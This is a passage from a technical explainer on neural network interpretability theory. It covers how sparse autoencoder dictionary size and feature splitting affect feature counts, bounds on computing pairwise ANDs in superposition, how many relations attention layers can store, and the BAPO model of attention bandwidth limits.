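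Larger dictionaries also weren't always better. He and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. On the outputs of attention sublayers, the 65,000-entry dictionaries preserved performance less consistently across layers than the 16,000-entry ones with the same number of active features. The researchers suggest that the larger dictionaries had broken stable features into less consistent pieces.

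### When one feature becomes several

This breaking up is called feature splitting. In the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The number of features in a model therefore depends partly on how finely concepts are divided.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) traces splitting to the training objective. Suppose a model represents both "base64", a way of writing data as text, and the narrower "digits in base64". A dictionary that keeps both features needs two active entries to describe a base64 digit, whereas one with separate entries for digits and letters in base64 needs only one. A training objective that penalises activity therefore favours dropping the general feature. The paper concludes that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", even where the hierarchy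 would describe the model better.

Features with more than one dimension pose another problem. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that vary continuously along a curve or surface. A dictionary of fixed directions can only approximate such a feature piece by piece, and adding entries can keep improving the approximation. The reconstruction error would then fall steadily as the dictionary grew, as it would if the new entries captured rare features, even though the model had only one feature there.

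Autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point can learn different features, so comparing dictionaries of the same size doesn't settle how many features a model holds either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares four types of autoencoder on three open models and concludes that similar behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives a more optimistic account of these differences. It assumes that a model has a fixed set of basic features, or atoms, and proves that under certain conditions a dictionary too small to hold them all will still recover the most common ones. A larger dictionary recovers the same atoms and adds rarer ones. The guarantee is weak for small dictionaries. For example, if an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary with a million entries is guaranteed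 to recover only on the order of a thousand atoms, though dictionaries in simulations recovered many more than the guarantee requires.

The theory predicts that many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Two directions matched if their overlap was at least 0.7. Random directions in these spaces would overlap far less, but this threshold still allows about half of a direction's squared length to differ. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that isn't designed to find sparse features.

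The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting return in larger dictionaries, and some did. In one 512-entry dictionary, a feature for inputs beginning with "a" detected 96% of those beginning with "ab". With 2,048 entries, a separate "ab" feature had appeared, and the general feature detected only 24% of those "ab" inputs. At the largest sizes, the general feature recovered. The loss did not occur when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest ones, which suggests that too strict a limit on active features had caused much of the splitting. This may explain why *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reach such different conclusions about hierarchies.

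These results are evidence for a stable core of common features, at least in embedding models, but they don't give the total number of features. The general and specific features in the tests were recovered best at 65,536 or 131,072 entries, the two largest sizes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* treats the true number of atoms as unknown and probably very large.

### Measures that might replace a count

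Borobia and colleagues found no geometric sign in average interference that researchers could use to choose the number of features in a dictionary. They measured how far 24 released autoencoder dictionaries and 16 feed-forward weight matrices were above the lowest possible average. Even with the best linear probes, all 40 had more interference than an equal number of random directions of the same width, and they exceeded the minimum by 0.6% to 20%. This is further evidence against the idea that training packs features better than chance, although a dictionary is only an estimate of a model's features.

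The excess seems to come from what the model learned. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one of the models had interference within 0.7% of the minimum in all ten layers tested. But we can learn little about dictionary size from the excess. For one small model, Borobia and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 33,000 and 65,000 entries and found excesses of 6.7%, 7.5% and 7.3%. Reaching the minimum wouldn't show that a dictionary is sound either. A dictionary that lists every perpendicular direction twice reaches it exactly, although no readout can distinguish the two copies.

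Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weight features by how much the model uses them. They run an autoencoder on many inputs and calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If four features have equal shares of the activation, F = 4. If one accounts for 97% and the others for 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives a measure of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

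This makes the result depend less on dictionary size, because rarely active entries add little. Bereska and colleagues report that the measure converges as the dictionary grows, given suitable sparsity settings, and that its correlation with the known amount of superposition in toy models was 0.94. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the measure peaked in the early feed-forward sublayers and then declined.

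The weighting also hides the rare features that make counting difficult. Suppose 1,000 common features share 90% of the activation equally, and a million rare ones share the other 10% equally. F is then about 2,800. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, but giving every feature its own perpendicular direction would take 1,001,000 dimensions. F is better for comparing how widely layers spread their activity than for estimating how many features a model can distinguish.

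## How many new features can a layer compute?

Storing a feature preserves a value the network already has. To compute a new feature, a layer must combine stored values and write the result where later layers can read it. If the network must be able to carry out any task from a large family, computing features takes far more width than storing them, because the network's parameters have to specify which combinations it computes.

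### The pairwise-AND problem

Much of the theory uses one test problem, which Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni introduced in 2024. The input is a vector of width d that stores m true-or-false features in superposition, with at most k of them active at once. For each of m′ specified pairs of these features, the network has to compute a new feature that is active exactly when both members of the pair are active, and store all m′ new features in superposition in another vector of width d. If the inputs include "is in French" and "is a recipe", one of the outputs might be "is a recipe in French".

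One ReLU neuron can compute one AND. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. Computing m′ ANDs this way takes m′ neurons. The question is how much narrower the layer can be if the ANDs share neurons.

### Counting the possible tasks

The first lower bound comes from Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They fix an architecture and treat its parameters as a string of bits. Each setting of the bits makes the network compute one function, so the same setting can't solve two tasks that require different outputs for some input. B bits have 2ᴮ settings, so a network that can solve any of N different tasks needs at least log₂ N bits.

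Suppose there are 100 input features and the task is an ordered list of 1,000 different ANDs. The inputs form 4,950 pairs, so there are 4,950 choices for the first AND, 4,949 for the second and 3,951 for the last. Multiplying these gives about 2¹²¹¹⁷ possible tasks, so the network needs about 12,100 bits to specify one, or 12 per AND. Some tasks may have shorter descriptions, but there are so few short strings that fewer than one task in a thousand can be described with even 12 fewer bits.

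To see how the requirement grows, fix the m′ pairs and vary only their order. There are m′! possible orders, and the logarithm of m′! is of order m′ log m′. A network with a fixed number of d × d weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of d² bits. Its width must therefore be at least of order

√(m′ log m′)

and a layer of width d can compute at most on the order of d²/log d new features.

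In the example, two 20 × 20 matrices with 16-bit weights would hold 12,800 bits, which is just enough. A width of 20 is only a minimum, and a working network may have to be much wider.

Adler and Shavit allow the network to be any function of its parameters and its input, so the bound doesn't depend on interference and holds for every activation function, whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition. It also holds for a task that involves no logic, where the network only has to rearrange m features into a given order. There are m! possible orders, so specifying one requires on the order of m log m bits. The bound measures how many bits it takes to specify which values go where.

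Part of this requirement applies only if the order of the outputs matters. In the example, about 8,500 of the 12,100 bits specify the order, and the other 3,600 specify which pairs to use. The order matters if later layers read each new feature from a particular direction, but when the whole network is trained together, later layers can adapt to whatever order the earlier ones produce. Without the order, the requirement still grows as m′ log m if the list contains a small enough share of all possible pairs. If it contains a fixed share, such as a fifth, the requirement grows only in proportion to m′. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest bounds may overstate the limits on tasks where the order doesn't matter.

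### Allowing for errors

Real networks make mistakes, and the simple count doesn't allow for any. If two tasks differ on only one input, a network that is always wrong on that input could use the same parameters for both.

Adler and Shavit deal with this by using only tasks that are very different from one another. Suppose the network may be wrong on a fraction δ of the test inputs, where δ is less than one half. They choose tasks so that every two differ on more than a fraction 2δ of those inputs. A network that is wrong on at most a fraction δ then agrees with its own task more often than with any other task in the set. Running it on all the test inputs would show which task it was meant to solve, so each task still needs its own parameters. Error-correcting codes use the same principle to recover a message after some of its symbols have changed.

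The AND problem has one test input for each of the m′ pairs, with only the two members of that pair active. Exactly one output should then be active, and the order of the list determines which one. Removing orders that are too similar from the m′! possible orders leaves at least ((1 − 2δ)m′)! tasks. With 1,000 ANDs and an error rate δ of 10%, this is 800!, which requires about 6,600 bits instead of the 8,500 needed for all 1,000! orders. The number of bits still grows at the same rate as m′ increases.

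Shi and colleagues stress that the permitted error rate refers to the special test inputs, not to inputs in general. In the example with 100 features, only 1,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs are on the list, so a network that always outputs zero is right on 80% of inputs with two active features. A network that only had to be right on 79% of those inputs would therefore need no parameters.

### A network that nearly reaches the bound

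Adler and Shavit also designed a network that solves every task in the family without errors when at most two input features are active. It has a constant number of layers and a width of order √m′ · log m′, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(log m′).

Each input feature has a random code, a set of about log m coordinates that are set to 1 when the feature is active. To read a feature, the network averages the vector over the coordinates in its code. The average is 1 if the feature is active. If the feature is inactive, the average is small because two random codes rarely share many coordinates.

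The network also assigns each output AND a random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an output channel. Each input of the AND adds 1 to every neuron in the channel when it is active, and each neuron has a bias of −1. The neurons therefore output 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. The network then averages over the channel to get the value of the AND and writes it into the output vector using a new random code. Further ReLUs round values close to 0 or 1 to exactly 0 or 1.

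Some of these steps pass through a list of all m or m′ features, which would be far too wide for the network. But those steps are linear, so Adler and Shavit multiply the matrices together in advance. The finished network contains only d × d matrices and has no separate neuron for each feature.

This design fails if a feature appears in too many ANDs, because the feature then sends a signal to too many channels, creating more accidental signals than the design can remove. With a million outputs, it works for features that appear in at most about 32 ANDs, the fourth root of a million. Two such features share only a few neurons by chance, about as many as one real channel contains. The accidental signals from these shared neurons are spread over many channels, so averaging and thresholding can remove them.

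Features that appear in more ANDs than this are handled differently. There can be fewer than about 63,000 of them in the example, since a million ANDs have only two million inputs in total. Each one sends its signal to a random set of neurons that doesn't depend on the ANDs it appears in, and the network reads the AND of two such features from the neurons they share. If only one of an AND's inputs is such a feature, the other input sends its signal to some of that feature's neurons. Features that appear in more than about 1,000 ANDs get their own coordinates in the input vector, and an extra neuron detects when two of them are active together and blocks the false outputs this would cause.

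Since the codes are random, a particular draw might not work. The designer can test the network on every pair of active inputs and draw new codes if any output is wrong. Each step produces exact zeros and ones, so errors don't build up when many such networks are chained.

The main weakness is the limit of two active features. Adler and Shavit handle k active features by running many copies of the network, so that every active pair is separated from the other active features in at least one copy. This multiplies the width by up to about k · 2ᵏ · log m. For 50 active features, 2ᵏ alone is about 10¹⁵, so the construction is impractical at the levels of activity found in language models.

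A network can share neurons this efficiently, but training doesn't always produce one that does. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), small networks trained with squared error computed only half of 100 simple functions, while networks trained with the fourth power of the error computed all 100 about equally well.

### The exponential gap and its conditions

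For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error tolerance, a width of order log m′ is enough to store m′ features so that linear probes can read them. Computing any ordered list of m′ ANDs takes a width of at least order √(m′ log m′). Adler and Shavit call this an exponential gap between representing features and computing them.

The comparison assumes a fixed depth and a fixed number of bits per weight. The limit on m′ depends on the total number of bits in the parameters, so adding layers or using more precise weights would raise the limit. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of how many features a network computes.

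The bound also applies to an architecture that can solve every task in the family. A trained language model computes only one function, which might have a short description. Adler and Shavit suggest extending the argument to language models by considering all the functions an architecture could learn from different training texts. If each sufficiently different ordering of the words in a training text produced a clearly different function, the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits for a text of r words. They haven't proved that reordering has this effect.

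The same condition matters for compressing models. If a network must still be able to compute any list of ANDs, there is a limit to how many weights or how much precision we can remove. Shi and colleagues caution that applying this limit to pruning a trained model would require showing that the model's task fits the assumptions.

### A fixed task can be much cheaper

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies the task of computing the AND of every pair of m features. For 1,000 features, this is 499,500 ANDs. The counting argument gives no useful bound here because there is only one possible task.

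The construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the input features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. A neuron outputs 0 if at most one of its features is active, 1 if two are active, 2 if three are active, and so on. To read the AND of two particular features, a probe averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 4,096 neurons and each feature connects to a random 10% of them. Two features then share about 41 neurons. If both are active along with one other feature, the average output of these shared neurons is about 1.1, because the third feature connects to about 10% of them and adds 1 to each of those. The average is about 0.2 if only one of the pair is active along with two other features, and about 0.03 if neither is active and three other features are. So comparing the average with a threshold halfway between 0.2 and 1.1 usually shows whether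 both features are active. Every other pair of features can be checked in the same way, using a different set of about 41 of the 4,096 neurons.

If every input feature has its own coordinate, the width this construction needs to keep the readout error within ε grows only as (log m)⁸/ε². This is slower than any power of m, but it isn't a practical estimate, because Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features.

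When the inputs are in superposition, each neuron has to read its features through probes, and the interference from these probes adds up. The theorem by Hänni and colleagues then gives a width that grows as √m, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε. Their abstract gives the weaker rate of m^(2/3). The number of outputs, m′, is about m²/2, so both rates are well below the √(m′ log m′) that an arbitrary ordered list requires.

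However, the all-pairs layer only postpones the selection of ANDs. If the next layer is supposed to use 1,000 particular ANDs in a particular order, its weights have to specify which ones, and the counting argument applies to those weights.

Hänni and colleagues proved that even a random layer makes all the ANDs readable, if its neurons have normally distributed weights and no bias. To read the AND of two features, a probe gives each neuron a positive weight if the neuron's own weights for the two features have the same sign, and a negative weight if they have opposite signs. When both features are active, weights of the same sign push a neuron's input further up or down than weights of opposite signs do. A ReLU removes the negative values, so the neurons with same-sign weights have a higher average output, and the reading is positive. When one of the features is inactive, its weight doesn't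 affect the neuron's output, so the positive and negative contributions to the reading cancel on average.

With superposed inputs and a fixed number of active features, this works even if m is any fixed power of d, and the error shrinks roughly as 1/√d. So a probe can detect an AND in a model that never learned to compute it and doesn't use it. Hänni and colleagues likewise conclude that some of the features sparse autoencoders find may play no part in the model's later computation.

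### Correcting errors between layers

A readout error of ε may be harmless after one layer, but the next layer's ANDs take these inexact values as inputs, so the errors can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs.

In the correction layer, each feature has a random set of neurons, with a random plus or minus sign for each neuron. The layer reads every feature approximately and adds its signed value to the feature's neurons. Without errors, each neuron's total would be a whole number. A staircase function made of ReLUs rounds the total to the nearest whole number, which removes any error below one third.

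How many features this can handle depends on the error in each neuron's total. With a fixed number of active features, each neuron is connected to about m/√d features. Each reading has an error of roughly 1/√d, and since the signs are random, the errors add up to about

√(m/√d) · 1/√d = √m / d^(3/4)

This stays small as long as m is below about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. A network of width d can then compute a logical circuit with about d^1.5 features per layer, using two network layers per circuit layer. The construction works on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep few features active at every stage. Shi and colleagues note that the proof for deep circuits is only a sketch.

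The table compares these results for 499,500 outputs, the number of pairs among 1,000 features. It uses natural logarithms and leaves out constants. The last two rows also leave out powers of logarithms, which can be huge, so they only indicate how fast the width grows.

| Task | Width | With 499,500 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Store m′ features | log m′ is sufficient | 13 |
| Compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs | √(m′ log m′) is necessary | 2,600 |
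| Compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, two inputs active | √m′ · log m′ is sufficient | 9,300 |
| Make all pairwise ANDs of m superposed features readable | √m is sufficient | 32 |
| Carry out a deep circuit with m features per layer | m^(2/3) is sufficient | 6,300 |

For a width d of 4,096, d^1.5 is about 260,000 and d² is about 17 million. Hänni and colleagues estimate informally that networks can store and compute with about d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors, which would match the information limit.

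### Exact thresholds for reading ANDs

The results so far leave out constants, which can change the required width by orders of magnitude. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the constants exactly for one simple model.

As in the calculation for reading single features, the m directions and the set of k active features are random. Each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of features has its own readout unit, which adds the readings of the two features and compares the total with a threshold. Without interference, the total would equal the number of active features in the pair (0, 1 or 2), and only 2 should count as an AND.

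The required width depends on where the threshold is and how strictly we count errors. The threshold can be halfway between 1 and 2, or at the position that works best. We can require the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero, or only require that all outputs be correct with probability approaching 1. The minimum widths below assume that log k is negligible compared with log m. The numbers in brackets are for a million features with 50 active, and come from the full formulas, which include log k.

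| Threshold | Expected number of errors approaches 0 | All outputs are probably correct |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway, at 3/2 | 16 k log m (14,200) | 8 k log m (13,000) |
| Best position | 4 k log m (9,800) | 2 k log m (9,300) |

The constants come from pairs with one active feature. Their total should be 1, so with the threshold at 3/2, interference must not exceed 1/2. Each reading has a spread of √(k/d), and the largest of m inactive readings is about √(2 log m) times that. If log k is negligible, the active feature's own interference is small in comparison, so the condition is

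√(2k log m / d) < 1/2

which gives d > 8k log m. The expected number of errors is a stricter measure because it includes rare cases in which one active feature has an unusually high reading and many of its pairs fail together. The interference on a pair then has a spread of √(2k/d) instead of √(k/d), and the required width doubles.

Raising the threshold helps because far more pairs have one active feature than two. With a million features and 50 active, about 50 million pairs have one active and only 1,225 have two, so the pairs with two need a smaller safety margin. In the limit, the threshold can move almost to 2, which doubles the margin for pairs with one active feature and divides the required width by four.

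The choice changes the width by a factor of 1.5 in the example, rather than 8 as in the limit, because log 50 isn't negligible compared with log 1,000,000. These widths are also approximations for large k. With the more exact values that Li and colleagues use in their simulations, the smallest width falls from about 9,300 to 6,000.

One of these simulations had 1,024 active features out of about a trillion. With a threshold close to the best position, the outputs were entirely correct in 3,984 of 4,096 trials. With the halfway threshold and the same width, they were entirely correct in only 2. The two ways of counting errors can differ greatly. In another simulation, with an astronomically large number of features, all 4,096 trials were entirely correct, although the expected number of errors was about 3 × 10¹⁹.

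Reading ANDs directly also takes more width than reading the features themselves. For a million features with 50 active, the corresponding formula for single features gives a width of about 3,200, roughly a third of the lowest value in the table. With ANDs, one threshold for all pairs has to lie below the sum of the two lowest active readings and above the sum of the highest active and highest inactive readings, which leaves less room for interference. A network that first identified the active features and then combined them would need only the smaller width, but it would also need another layer.

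These thresholds apply to random inputs. If the readout with the halfway threshold has to work for every set of k active features, the required width grows as k² log m, as it does for reading single features.

The results also cover only the width of the stored vector. Computing all pairs of a million features would need 5 × 10¹¹ readout units, one for each pair, so the ANDs don't share neurons as they do in the other constructions. The model also doesn't store the outputs for another layer. With 50 active inputs there would be 1,225 active outputs, and computing all pairs of those would produce about 750,000 in the next layer. A deep network can't keep doing this and has to select which combinations to compute.

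### An estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model

The counting bound gives a rough ceiling for a model such as Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096. Suppose each layer receives a million features. These form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so specifying one pair takes 39 bits. A feed-forward sublayer in this model has about 135 million parameters, which hold about 2.2 billion bits at 16 bits each. That is enough to specify about 56 million ANDs in order. If all 7 billion parameters were used this way, the ceiling for the whole model would be about 2.9 billion ANDs.

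These figures depend heavily on how many bits of each parameter training can use. With 2 usable bits instead of 16, the ceilings fall to about 7 million for the sublayer and 360 million for the model. At 16 bits, the ceiling for the sublayer rises to about 167 million if the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

The number of ANDs that we know how to compute is much lower. For two active inputs, Adler and Shavit's construction computes m′ outputs with a width of √m′ · log m′ times a constant. If the constant were 1 and the logarithm natural, the layer could compute about 120,000 outputs. But the proof doesn't determine the constant. If it were 10, the number would fall to about 2,700, which is less than the layer's width, so each output could just as well have its own neuron. For 50 active inputs, the construction gives no useful guarantee at this width.

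The exponential gap also matters less at this scale than the growth rates suggest. Guha's estimate of 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B is close to the ceiling of 56 million ANDs per sublayer, although allowing more overlap would raise the storage estimate to 10¹⁷ or more. Whether such a model first runs out of room for features or of parameters to compute them depends on constants that nobody has measured, including how much overlap its readouts can tolerate and how many bits it takes to specify a typical feature. A feature that depends on dozens of others could take far more than the 39 bits of a pairwise AND, while a group of features that follow a common rule could take far fewer.

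## How many relations between tokens can attention handle?

A feed-forward sublayer works on one position at a time, so it can use information from elsewhere in the text only after attention has brought it to that position. Attention has two limits. A layer's queries and keys can detect only a limited number of matches between tokens, and only a limited amount of information about the earlier text can reach any one position. A model may reach one of these limits while still far from the other.

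### Counting the matches a layer can store

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) treats recognition as a graph problem with m tokens and m′ relations, each an ordered pair of tokens such as "France" and "Paris". Given any subset of the tokens as context, the attention layer has to find all the stored relations between them. A head's score for a pair is the inner product of one token's query and the other's key. In Adler's main model, the layer reports a relation if any head's score for the pair is above a threshold.

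Adler measures the size of the layer by its total key dimension, which is the number of heads times the width of each head's keys. For vectors of width d, the query and key matrices together hold 2d numbers for every key dimension. As with lists of ANDs, the weights must have enough bits to specify which graph the layer stores. With b bits per number, this gives

total key dimension ≥ log₂(number of possible graphs) / (2bd)

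The graph contains m′ of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the right-hand side grows as (m′/d)·log(m²/m′) if b is fixed. Adler also proves a bound of this form for weights of unlimited precision, if the scores clear the threshold by a fixed margin and the weights and embeddings are not too large.

The bound assumes that the token vectors don't depend on the graph the layer has to store. Adler writes that it still applies with learned embeddings, but it fails if training can adapt the embeddings to the graph. Suppose each token has one target, and half of its vector holds its own random code while the other half holds its target's code. A single head can then find every relation by matching the target code in one token's vector to another token's own code, which takes a width of only order log m. The information about the graph is then in the embedding table, which has 131 million entries for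 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Earlier layers could also write such codes into the residual stream, using their own parameters. The bound therefore limits what a layer's queries and keys can add to the information already in the vectors they receive.

### Random signatures

Adler also gives a construction that nearly reaches the bound. In the simplest case, every token has its own coordinate and exactly one target. Each token's key is a random signature, a list of d_k signs that are each +1 or −1, and its query is its target's signature. The score for a correct pair is then exactly d_k, because every sign matches, while the scores for wrong pairs are typically about √d_k in size. With a threshold of d_k/2, one head whose width is of order log m separates all the correct pairs from the wrong ones.

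If there are more tokens than dimensions, their vectors overlap, so the head must first identify the token from its vector. Multiplying the vector by the transposed embedding matrix gives a list with a 1 for the right token and an error of about 1/√d for every other token. The head then applies the signatures to this list. Adler merges these two linear steps in advance, as Adler and Shavit did in their network for ANDs.

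These errors make several small heads better than one large head, even when each token has only one target. Suppose a head is responsible for B tokens and their targets. Errors from all B tokens leak into the query, and errors from all B targets leak into the key. Their product adds noise of about

(B/d)·√(d_k log m)

to each score, against a signal of d_k. To keep the noise below the signal, the width of the head must be at least of order (B/d)² log m. A single head has to serve all m tokens, so it needs a width of order (m/d)² log m. With m/d heads that serve d tokens each, every head needs a width of only order log m, and the total is (m/d) log m.

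For 32,000 tokens with one target each and a width of 4,096, eight heads of width 15 would be enough if we ignore the constants and use base-2 logarithms. They would use 120 key dimensions in total, compared with more than 900 for a single head. The comparison holds only for this design, since Adler does not rule out a better one with a single head. The advantage of several heads also depends on a nonlinear step. If the layer simply added the scores of all the heads, they would be equivalent to one wide head and the noise would return. Taking the maximum prevents this, as does the softmax that turns scores into attention weights in real transformers.

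Attention needs a larger total key dimension when tokens have several targets. Adler splits the relations into groups in which no token appears twice as a source or twice as a target, and assigns each group to a head. The total key dimension then grows as (m′/d + Δ)·log m′, where Δ is the largest number of relations that any token has. For softmax attention, Adler proves a guarantee only for graphs with one target per token, and it requires another factor of log m. Whether that factor is necessary is an open problem.

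For a million relations among 32,000 tokens at a width of 4,096, (m′/d)·log₂ m is about 244 × 15, or 3,700 key dimensions. Llama 2 7B has this width and vocabulary, and each of its layers has 32 heads of width 128, for a total of 4,096 key dimensions. By this estimate, one layer can hold roughly a million arbitrary relations. But the estimate omits constant factors, and the minimum from counting is much lower. Specifying such a graph takes about 11.4 million bits, which would fit in 87 key dimensions at 16 bits per weight, or about 700 at 2 bits. However, a common word with thousands of partners would make Δ larger than 244 and raise the guaranteed width well above 3,700.

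### What trained layers need

Adler trained small layers of this kind on random graphs with one target per token. The graphs had 64 to 512 tokens, the vectors had 16 to 64 dimensions, and each context contained 16 tokens. As the total key dimension increased, accuracy stayed low and then jumped to nearly perfect within a narrow range. The smallest total that worked was about 1.19 times (m log m)/d, and this formula explained 94% of the variation between settings. In further tests with eight tokens per dimension, up to 4,096 tokens in 512 dimensions, the required total grew slowly with m, roughly in line with the predicted logarithm.

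The best number of heads rose roughly in proportion to m/d, as the noise argument predicts. In the main experiments, the heads at the threshold were only 5 to 24 dimensions wide. Each token had one target, so the advantage of extra heads can't have come from attending to several targets at once.

Adler also varied the number of targets per token, using 128 tokens in 32 dimensions. The number of key dimensions needed scaled with the number of relations rather than the number of tokens, at about 0.46·(m′/d)·log₂ m. If that constant still holds for graphs thousands of times larger, the example would need about 1,700 key dimensions instead of 3,700.

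These layers had no softmax and didn't move any information, so Adler added the missing parts in three further experiments:

- **Softmax.** The layers needed a larger total key dimension, and several heads still did better than one whenever there were many more tokens than dimensions.
- **Value routing.** The layer had to retrieve a vector belonging to the target instead of just identifying the target. With 64 tokens in 16 dimensions, a single head levelled off at a high error, while four or more heads brought the error down sharply. With 32 dimensions, the gap was small, and a single head sometimes did better than 16 very narrow ones.
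- **A full transformer layer.** Adler trained one complete layer on top of frozen embeddings from GPT-2, using its 6,144 most common tokens and a width of 768. The layer had to recall the stored partner of a token and then find which token was paired with that partner in the context.

In the full layer, models with several heads came close to perfect accuracy at a total key dimension of 512. With a single head and a total of 256 or more, some runs fell to zero accuracy and the rest reached only about 81%. The context encoded each pair as the sum of two token vectors, so the layer never had to attend to two positions. Too many heads could also lower accuracy, as happened when a total key dimension of 64 was split into eight heads of eight dimensions each.

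Adler suggests that interference explains why large models have so many narrow heads (GPT-3 has 96 per layer). This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can yet list the relations that a trained model's attention uses.

### Heads that share work

Adler's construction assigns each relation to one head, but trained networks often spread a task over several heads. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies small models trained to solve N regression tasks at once. With enough heads, each task got its own pair of heads. With more than two heads but fewer than 2N, the tasks shared heads. In a model with three heads and two tasks, all three heads contributed to both tasks, and one head had a negative effect on one prediction and a positive effect on the other.

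Language models show signs of the same thing. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention sublayers into simpler units, each of which attends between particular kinds of token. About 25% of the units it found were spread across more than one head. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives preliminary evidence from a small transformer, where no head put more than about 80% of its attention on the correct token. Concentrating one head's attention further, with the others still active, often made the model worse, which suggests the heads had adjusted to one another's errors.

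Sharing causes errors when a head runs out of dimensions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) trained toy models in which a head of width 5 had to match 20 features. Most of the directions the head used still corresponded to a single feature, and the remaining features mostly shared the weakest direction. The model couldn't distinguish those features, so it could match a feature with the wrong partner.

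### Relations that follow a rule

Adler's relations are between whole tokens, but attention can also match features. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, the post that introduced the pairwise-AND problem, considers rules such as "if the query is a first name, attend to surnames". For each rule, it adds a matrix made from the two feature directions to the head's query-key matrix, then compresses the total to fit the width of the head. By a heuristic calculation, interference drowns out the signal at about one rule per parameter, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is close to Adler's result, in which each relation takes about log m key parameters.

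The same post shows how a head can far exceed this limit when the rules share a common structure. Suppose a head should attend from any feature to earlier occurrences of the same feature. The identity matrix does this for every feature at once, and a compressed version fits into one head. More generally, if a single rotation takes every feature to its partner, one head can check exponentially many pairs. The post gives the example of a rotation that takes each wife's direction to her husband's, but notes that real models probably don't have such a rotation for those pairs.

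So the example's estimate of a million relations applies to arbitrary pairs that the layer has to memorise one by one. How many relations a real layer handles depends on how far training can arrange the features so that one matrix serves many pairs.

### How much can reach one position

Recognising a match is not enough if the answer depends on many tokens together. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, proposed a model of this limit, the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. It cuts the input at an arbitrary point and restricts what can cross from the earlier part to the later part:

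- a summary of at most a bits, computed from the earlier part alone
- at most b tokens from the earlier part, which attention chooses after taking the later part into account

The summary can't depend on the later part because tokens in these transformers attend only to what precedes them. Attention must select or reject each earlier token separately, and if it selects more than b of them, the answer must be right whichever b are passed on. Computation on either side of the cut is unlimited. A task is "BAPO-easy" if some fixed a and b are enough for inputs of every length, and "BAPO-hard" otherwise. The next table shows some results for inputs of length n.

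| Task | What must cross the cut | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Find the bit at a given position | 1 token | Easy |
| Check whether two sets have no element in common | 1 bit and 1 token | Easy |
| Check whether any earlier number adds up with the last one to a multiple of a fixed number | 1 token | Easy |
| The same with two earlier numbers and the last one | Bits times tokens must grow at least in proportion to n | Hard |
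| Decide whether there are more ones than zeros | About log₂ n bits | Hard |
| Decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph | Bits or tokens must grow at least as the cube root of the number of connections | Hard |

The proof for ones and zeros shows how these arguments work. If the summary has too few bits to give every possible count its own code, two earlier parts with different numbers of ones must share a summary. Schnabel and colleagues arrange the inputs so that the tokens selected by attention can also be the same in both cases. They then add a later part that makes ones the majority in only one case. The model receives identical information in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them.

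They tested GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families, which had to answer without reasoning first. Most models did well on the easy tasks at every length, though they had the most trouble with pair matching. On the hard tasks, accuracy was low or fell quickly, and at length 200 even the large models did no better than guessing. The pattern was similar on more realistic tasks, where the models were much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones than at deciding whether most reviews were positive.

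Lack of space in the vectors can't explain the failure on ones and zeros. At length 200 the count fits into 8 bits, a tiny fraction of what one vector can hold, and a single attention head could compute the share of ones by averaging over all the tokens. Schnabel and colleagues therefore distinguish the bandwidth of the architecture from the "effective bandwidth" that trained models use for exact answers. Their results suggest that the effective bandwidth is a small constant. They don't know why it is so low, but one of their suggestions is that low bandwidth may help models generalise when they predict ordinary text.

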